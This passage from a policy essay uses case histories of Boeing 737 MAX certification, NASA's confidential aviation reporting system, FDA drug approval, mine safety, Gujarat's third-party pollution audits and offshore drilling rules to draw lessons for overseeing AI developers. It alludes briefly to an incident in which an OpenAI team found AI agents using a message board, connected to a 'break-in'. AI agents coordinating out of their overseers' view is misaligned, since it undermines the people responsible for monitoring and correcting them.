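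Few MAX pilots had known that MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents several things Boeing knew that others did not.

| What Boeing knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|
| In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes four seconds | The FAA, airlines and pilots |
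| In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the stabiliser further at low speed | The FAA officials who, within hours, let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| By August 2017 an alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | The FAA and airlines, until after the Lion Air crash |

At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to downplay MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each plane it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had placed firm orders for 200 of the planes.

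### What each review could see

| Review | Access | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian accident investigators | Wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records | The false readings came from a second-hand sensor that a Florida workshop had calibrated wrongly |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Four weeks of meetings, including two weeks with certification records held by Boeing | The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then passed them to Boeing's unit |
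| House committee | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, and whistleblowers | Boeing's commercial motives, and internal warnings that never reached the FAA |

The accident investigators could explain the most about the flights themselves, but they did not always agree. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB, the American accident investigator, objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB had already questioned how Boeing and the FAA predicted pilots' reactions. Its September 2019 recommendations called for better flight testing, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

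The FAA commissioned the technical review and set its scope, much as OpenAI did with METR's researchers, but it let the review's chairs widen that scope, which they did. The team had no maintenance expert, so it could not judge whether the design suited maintenance crews. The review was strongest on engineering. It found, for example, that Boeing had checked how the plane handled after the stabiliser had moved for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS could move it about a third faster. The assumption that pilots would react within three seconds dated from a time when they watched the autopilot constantly.

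Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsher than that of the other reviews. But the committee published many of the emails and interviews it relied on, so readers can check much of the case against Boeing. Neither the engineers nor the accident investigators had tried to find out why Boeing wanted MCAS to attract so little attention.

The reviews also differed on delegation, which the House committee called excessive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. The second view fits the evidence better, because the FAA also made mistakes in work it had not delegated. Its staff approved the removal of MCAS from the manual without asking whether the system had changed. Delegating less to Boeing would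 therefore have helped only if the FAA had enough experienced engineers to do the work itself.

### The grounding as a release gate

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 it told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. In an analysis the next month, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

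The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, although many people had expected a quick software update. The FAA (2021) listed the problems it wanted solved, starting with the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time they showed too steep an angle. Pilots could always overpower the revised software. Airlines also had to test the sensors on each plane, fly it once without passengers and train their pilots in a simulator.

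Boeing designed the changes to the 737 MAX, but FAA pilots tested them in flight, and the head of the agency also flew the plane. In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review the proposed training, Good Morning America reported. The FAA lifted the grounding that November.

Each country decides which aircraft may use its airspace, but before the crashes most regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American planes. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the technical review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. European regulators ran their own test flights and cleared the MAX in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023.

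These separate decisions made it much harder to return the plane to service too early. If the FAA had given in to pressure from Boeing, the company still could not have sold the plane to European airlines. By contrast, OpenAI alone decided when to end its delay of Astra. Separate reviews take longer, and a foreign government can have political reasons for delay, but the European and Canadian reviews led to improvements that Congress later made compulsory.

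### The 2020 reform act

The crashes changed the direction of certification reform in Congress. On 5 October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that made it harder for the FAA to take certification work back from manufacturers. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act reversed that direction in December 2020. It had support from both parties and passed as part of a large spending bill.

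The act made several changes:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the plane without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.
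- Manufacturers must adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.
- New airliner designs certified after 27 December 2022 must have a modern alerting system.
- Independent experts must review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated powers.

Several of these provisions address specific findings of the reviews. The first provision would have made it illegal for Boeing to hide the redesign of MCAS. But the act left delegation in place, and the FAA still had to write the detailed rules. It did not finish its rule on safety management systems until April 2024.

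### The 2022 extension

The first dispute was over the alerting requirement. As the deadline approached, Boeing had not finished certifying the two remaining versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10. It argued that pilots who switched between versions would be safer with the same cockpit in all of them, and its chief executive suggested that Boeing might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the victims opposed extending the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions, again through a spending bill.

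In return, Congress required two improvements on every MAX, including those already flying. One is a software estimate of the plane's angle of attack, to check the two physical sensors. The other lets pilots silence a false stall warning, which had distracted the crews in both crashes. Newly built planes must have both improvements starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and the whole fleet must have them starting three years after.

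This was a rollback, since Congress removed a safety requirement just before it took effect. But the original rule would not have made the MAX planes already in service any safer, so replacing it with the new duties may have made the fleet as a whole safer. The weakness was the timing, because the new duties depended on a certificate that Boeing did not receive until October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Airlines therefore have until October 2029 to finish the work, more than ten years after the second crash.

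### The door panel

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets, and someone closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the work. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had failed to make the company fix repeated problems of this kind.

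FAA inspectors had cleared this plane themselves. In 2019 the agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and begun issuing all of them itself. The inspectors could not catch the missing bolts, because the bolts belonged behind a cabin wall and no record showed that anyone had removed them. An inspector who checks a finished plane depends on the factory's paperwork, just as a financial auditor depends on the client's.

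The 2020 act dealt mainly with design, while the door panel failed because of poor factory work. The accident is therefore weak evidence against the act's rules on new designs, but better evidence that Boeing's wider culture had not changed enough.

The expert panel that the act created reached a similar conclusion in February 2024. It had begun work before the door accident, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and confusion about how to report concerns. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which made retaliation against its members less likely, but managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

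Pressure on these employees continued. In September 2025 the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those related to the door panel, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The 2020 act had banned this kind of interference.

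### The production cap and the return of Boeing's powers

In January 2024 the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month, its strongest response to the door accident and one that needed no new law. For a company with thousands of unfilled orders, such a limit could cost far more than a $3.1 million fine. But Boeing built well below the limit that year, partly because of a strike, so the cap did not restrict production until 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October after inspecting the production lines, Fortune (2025) reported.

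The next steps are less clear. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reported that the FAA dropped the fixed cap in March 2026 and began to judge increases on Boeing's performance. In May, Boeing's *737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) announced that the company was moving to 47 aircraft a month after a review with the FAA. Either way, the agency still influenced how fast Boeing could raise production.

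The FAA also began to return to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the power in full for the 737 MAX and the 787 (FAA, 2026). Airways notes that this power covers individual planes and does not let Boeing approve the MAX's design.

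Alternating weeks made a useful trial because the same factory built both groups of planes. Regulators seldom test a relaxation of oversight this carefully. But the result shows only that Boeing's inspectors found about as much as the FAA's. Both could miss the same hidden fault, as the FAA's inspectors had with the door panel, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the two sets of inspections. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, where they might have noticed the missing bolts. Any safety gain depends on the FAA keeping those inspectors on the factory floor.

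In late 2026 the FAA still had several controls on Boeing. In May 2025 it had renewed the company's delegated powers for only three years, so it will have to review them again in 2028. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the new 737 production line Boeing was opening had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver planes. The FAA had relaxed its emergency measures in stages, but the main structure of the 2020 act remained.

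### A reporting system that has lasted since 1976

An older aviation reform has lasted much longer. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way of warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

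The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Many pilots did not trust the promise, because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how NASA handles reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics about things that went wrong. A lawyer checks each report first and passes anything about a crime or an accident to the authorities with the sender's name attached. Specialists analyse the remaining reports and may telephone the sender for details. They then remove every name and return the identifying part of the form to the sender, stamped with the date. This gives the sender proof of filing and leaves NASA with no record of who sent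 the report. If a report describes an urgent danger, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it.

The FAA may not use a report to the system as evidence against the person who sent it, and may not ask NASA who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence, provided the violation was accidental, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years.

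Reynard, who directed the system, considered the first protection essential but thought a system might work without the second. In 1979 the FAA narrowed its original promise not to punish people. Reynard believed this probably saved the system, because the FAA would eventually have ended both the broader promise and the programme. A partial rollback can therefore help a reform last if it removes the feature that makes powerful opponents want to abolish the reform.

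A neutral host matters because people who file reports have to trust whoever promises them immunity. By 2012 NASA had received a million reports and had never broken a sender's confidentiality, its director said in *ASRS marks 1 million reports* (Wood, 2012). By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million and issued over 8,150 alerts. The system also doesn't threaten anyone's profits, whereas a rule that caps production or requires a new cockpit costs Boeing money for as long as it lasts. The system's weak point is its funding, which comes from the FAA. InvestigateWest quoted the director complaining that the budget had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports rose sharply.

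The same design could suit AI companies, where employees often see a problem before it causes harm. When an OpenAI team spotted the agents' message board in May 2026, a confidential channel to a neutral body would have given them another way to report it. A channel modeled on the aviation system would not have protected OpenAI after the break-in, because that system excludes accidents.

NASA also cannot make anyone act on what it learns. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an airline captain complained through NASA's reporting system that the plane's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA, which had the power to ground the MAX, left it in service for another four months.

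## What studies of many accidents show

Three Mile Island, Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX are atypical cases, famous partly because large reforms followed. Anyone who studied only cases like these would expect too much reform after the next accident. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing many accidents, including ones that changed little. They can also run experiments on some questions, such as whether auditors tell the truth.

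### Whether accidents change the law

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) compares American policy after disasters in four fields: aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He looks for changes in how people see the problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. He finds that some fields learned more than others. The conditions he examines include media attention, how widely the public is concerned, whether advocacy groups exist, and whether someone has already worked out a policy.

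Earthquakes and hurricanes show that whether a disaster leads to change depends on more than the amount of damage. Birkland notes that outside California, the public is much less aware of the earthquake risk than specialists are. But seismologists and engineers press for stronger buildings between disasters. In earlier research, Birkland found no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them.

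Four fields are too few to show how often a disaster leads to a law, and the homeland security case depends heavily on one event, the September 11 attacks. The comparison is better evidence for Kingdon's view that reform depends on people who have prepared a policy beforehand.

### A release gate that has lasted since 1938

Scholars often say that new regulation follows tragedy. Carpenter and Sin (2007) call this a "commonplace assertion" in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* and examine it using one law, the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A rival explanation is capture theory, in which industries obtain the regulation that suits them.

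Work on the bill began years before the tragedy. After Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought stronger powers, and Congress held hearings on successive versions in 1933, 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups.

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture's safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. The law did not require a safety test, so the FDA had to act against the product over its name, because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not.

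Mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. The deaths helped end the deadlock, but it also ended because in March Congress had settled a long dispute over which agency would police drug advertising.

The deaths had a clearer effect on the content of the act. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history, lists what the agency had wanted from a new law, including food standards, factory inspections, control of advertising and a ban on false claims about what drugs could cure. The list does not include safety testing before sale. Congress added that requirement after the deaths, and the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* notes that no earlier law had required companies to test drugs before selling them.

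This first release gate was weak, because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days. Congress strengthened it in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects abroad. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and the scandal revived his stalled bill. The final version dropped his main proposals on prices, but it required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

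The thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, so the requirement to prove that drugs work owed more to Kefauver's earlier campaign than to the birth defects. Kefauver already had a bill ready, and the disaster brought it the votes to pass, including the part that went beyond safety.

The requirement that the FDA review new drugs before they are sold is still in force 88 years after Roosevelt signed the act. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the Reason Foundation's review of Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA, calls the power to keep new drugs off the market the agency's most important. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA can approve some drugs for serious diseases on earlier evidence. Both changes give companies faster decisions, but a company still cannot choose a more lenient reviewer or sell a new drug without approval.

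### How quickly companies forget

A law can outlast the people who remember the accident. Caution inside a company may not. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied whether American coal mines became safer after a disaster. He used federal records of 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006, from a sample of 20,864 mines. BYU, the university where he taught, summarised the results:

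| Event | Effect on the risk of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 percent lower | Two years, then faded and was gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 percent lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | About 2.5 to 3 percent lower | Strongest after three or four years, then faded |

The smaller effect on other mines may prevent more accidents in total. If a thousand other mines had the same risk as the one where the accident happened, a 3 percent reduction at each would prevent about 35 times as many accidents as an 85 percent reduction at that one mine. Madsen thought that stricter regulation probably explained why the effect on other mines grew over time. If so, the government may do more to spread the benefit of a lesson than the company that had the accident.

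Madsen had expected companies to remember accidents for longer. He pointed out that 37 percent of mine workers left their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the workers at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later. Fatal accidents are also rare, about one every 250 years at an average mine, so a manager who abandons a precaution will probably not see one for decades.

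Madsen could not determine from his data why the risk fell. Managers may have become more careful, inspectors may have visited more often, or mines may have temporarily produced less coal, which would also reduce accidents. The weak effect of minor accidents is consistent with other cases, though it is counterintuitive. For example, the valve failure at Davis-Besse did not lead to clearer instructions at Three Mile Island before the accident there. Madsen recommended that companies study minor accidents more closely and that investigators focus on what happened rather than whom to punish.

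He could measure all this because a federal agency collects accident records from every mine. Public databases of AI incidents, by contrast, rely heavily on news reports and on what companies choose to disclose, so if recorded incidents fell after a reform, AI might have become safer or reporters might have lost interest.

Staff turnover is only one explanation for forgetting. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied drug companies to find out why organisations change back after they have learned something. They argue that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. The company then alternates between periods of learning and forgetting.

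Caution can therefore fade even if nobody leaves. Everyone at a drug company may remember a harmful product and still decide, after three years without another incident, that the next budget should go to new medicines. That is not always a mistake, since patients also suffer when a company develops nothing new. Training and written procedures address turnover by helping new employees learn what their predecessors knew, but a change of priorities needs a different remedy. Such a change is easier to resist if the safety staff have a budget and authority that the product teams cannot take away.

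A delay in responding to one serious error may also affect how well a company learns in later cycles, according to *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. This result is theoretical and needs testing against real companies. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, called for more research on how organisations lose what they learned from a crisis.

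### Whether auditors tell the truth

Outside audits could keep a company careful after the memory of an accident fades, provided the auditors report what they find. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

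*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants around the state's two largest cities that the researchers identified as subject to third-party audits. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They also sent engineers to measure pollution again at a sample of plants in both groups, soon after the auditors' visits.

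Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They did worse on suspended particles, a form of air pollution, putting only 7 percent of readings above the limit when the engineers put 59 percent above it. Many auditors seem to have taken no complete measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it should have cost to carry out. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than much lower readings.

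The new rules changed four things.

| Change | Problem it addressed | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor | None, because it began together with the next two |
| A common fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees | Plants could make payment depend on the result, and low fees did not cover the work | None |
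| Engineers rechecked 20 percent of readings without warning | Auditors could invent readings and expect nobody to notice | Tentative: under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Honest work took more effort but earned nothing extra | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but there was no random comparison |

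Together, the new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed, but they gave reasons to think the changes depended on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could take the extra money and keep inventing numbers if nobody rechecked the work. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract customers, even with engineers rechecking the work.

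The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear effect on air pollution. A few very dirty plants accounted for part of the estimate, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

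The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. These plants cut the most because the regulator was most likely to punish them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when a reading was slightly above it. Better information therefore changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the regulator was likely to punish what the auditor found.

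Gujarat kept part of the reform. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random across the state. J-PAL reports that the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but its description of the statewide system covers random assignment and a fixed price that plants pay, not rechecks or bonuses. In August 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental audits that also assign auditors at random and bar them from accepting gifts or auditing former clients. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025) quotes Nivit Kumar Yadav, of a Delhi environmental research group, who objected that the public rarely sees what such audits find.

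The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to bribe the engineers who rechecked their work. Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck, since a second engineer can take another sample from the same chimney within days. The PCAOB's inspectors check less directly, by reviewing an auditor's paperwork. The closest equivalent for AI would be to have someone else repeat some of the auditor's tests on the same model, which would require the developer to give a second outsider access.

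### Why some reforms survive

Gujarat's reform had the regulator's backing and evidence that it worked, but many reforms with both have still disappeared. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution trading, welfare and government purchasing after they became law. He argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangement of interests and creates a new one. Companies and voters then organise their affairs around the reform and would lose something if it ended.

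When Congress deregulated the airlines, for example, it abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines then built networks that depended on being free to choose both. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions but left Congress and the lobbyists free to add new ones, which they did. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, whose beneficiaries have defended it as President Lyndon Johnson expected. But Patashnik adds in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that a policy can unite its opponents too.

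People don't know when a safety valve has saved their lives, unlike a retired person who knows that Medicare paid for an operation. Safety rules therefore need other defenders, which might be companies that have already bought the equipment or an insurer like the one that covers only members of INPO.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

American rules on offshore drilling test Patashnik's theory. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and millions of barrels of oil escaped. According to Safety+Health's *Offshore drilling safety rule gets update*, investigators named as a main contributor the failure of the blowout preventer, the seabed equipment that should seal a well in an emergency. The government reorganised the regulator, then spent years on new rules.

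| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Obama | Splits the old regulator, so that one bureau leases the seabed and another enforces safety |
| April 2016 | Obama | Issues the Well Control Rule on blowout preventers, well design and monitoring |
| May 2019 | Trump | Loosens the rule |
| August 2023 | Biden | Reverses some of the 2019 changes |
| February 2026 | Trump | Proposes to loosen the rule again |
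| July 2026 | Trump | Merges the two bureaus |

Most of the 2016 rule survived its first rollback. According to the Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations*, the rollback left 274 of the original 342 provisions unchanged, revised 68 and added 33. The department also said that none of the revisions contradicted any of the 424 recommendations that various bodies made after the disaster. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the department had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.

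A count like this gives a minor definition the same weight as a pressure requirement. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which issued the 2019 revision, later said that the revision had weakened some safety provisions. In 2023 it required blowout preventers to be able to close and seal a well at the highest pressure the operator expects. Waivers had also weakened the rule in practice. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites reports that the bureau had granted 1,700 of them by the time it published the 2019 revision.

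The narrow 2026 proposal would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer. Companies would still use independent experts to verify their equipment, but would no longer have to send those experts' qualifications to the bureau unless it asked. The bureau would be less likely to notice that an expert was unqualified before something went wrong.

The merger goes further because it completely reverses a reform. The Obama administration had separated the bureaus so that officials who wanted more drilling would not also be responsible for its safety. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order that July, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the aim was efficiency, that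 officials had discussed reunification ever since the split, and that the oil industry had not pressed for it. Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent while making the new agency responsible for leasing seabed minerals. Even if Noe is right about the motive, a smaller staff with more duties will probably do less inspection.

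Patashnik's theory explains fairly well which parts survived. The 2016 rule adopted ten newer industry standards, and companies had spent money on equipment and procedures to meet it, so they had less reason to want the whole rule gone. No company's business depended on having two bureaus instead of one. The theory explains the timing less well. Both rounds of tightening came under Democratic presidents, and both attempts at loosening came under Trump.

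The legal form of each reform also affected how hard it was to undo. The Interior Department had split the old regulator by order and could merge the bureaus again the same way. Changing the Well Control Rule took longer, because the department had to publish a proposal, collect comments and defend the result in court. Opponents of the FDA's power over new drugs would have to get Congress to repeal it. They would also face drug companies that have spent years and large sums on trials and have little reason to let a competitor skip them.
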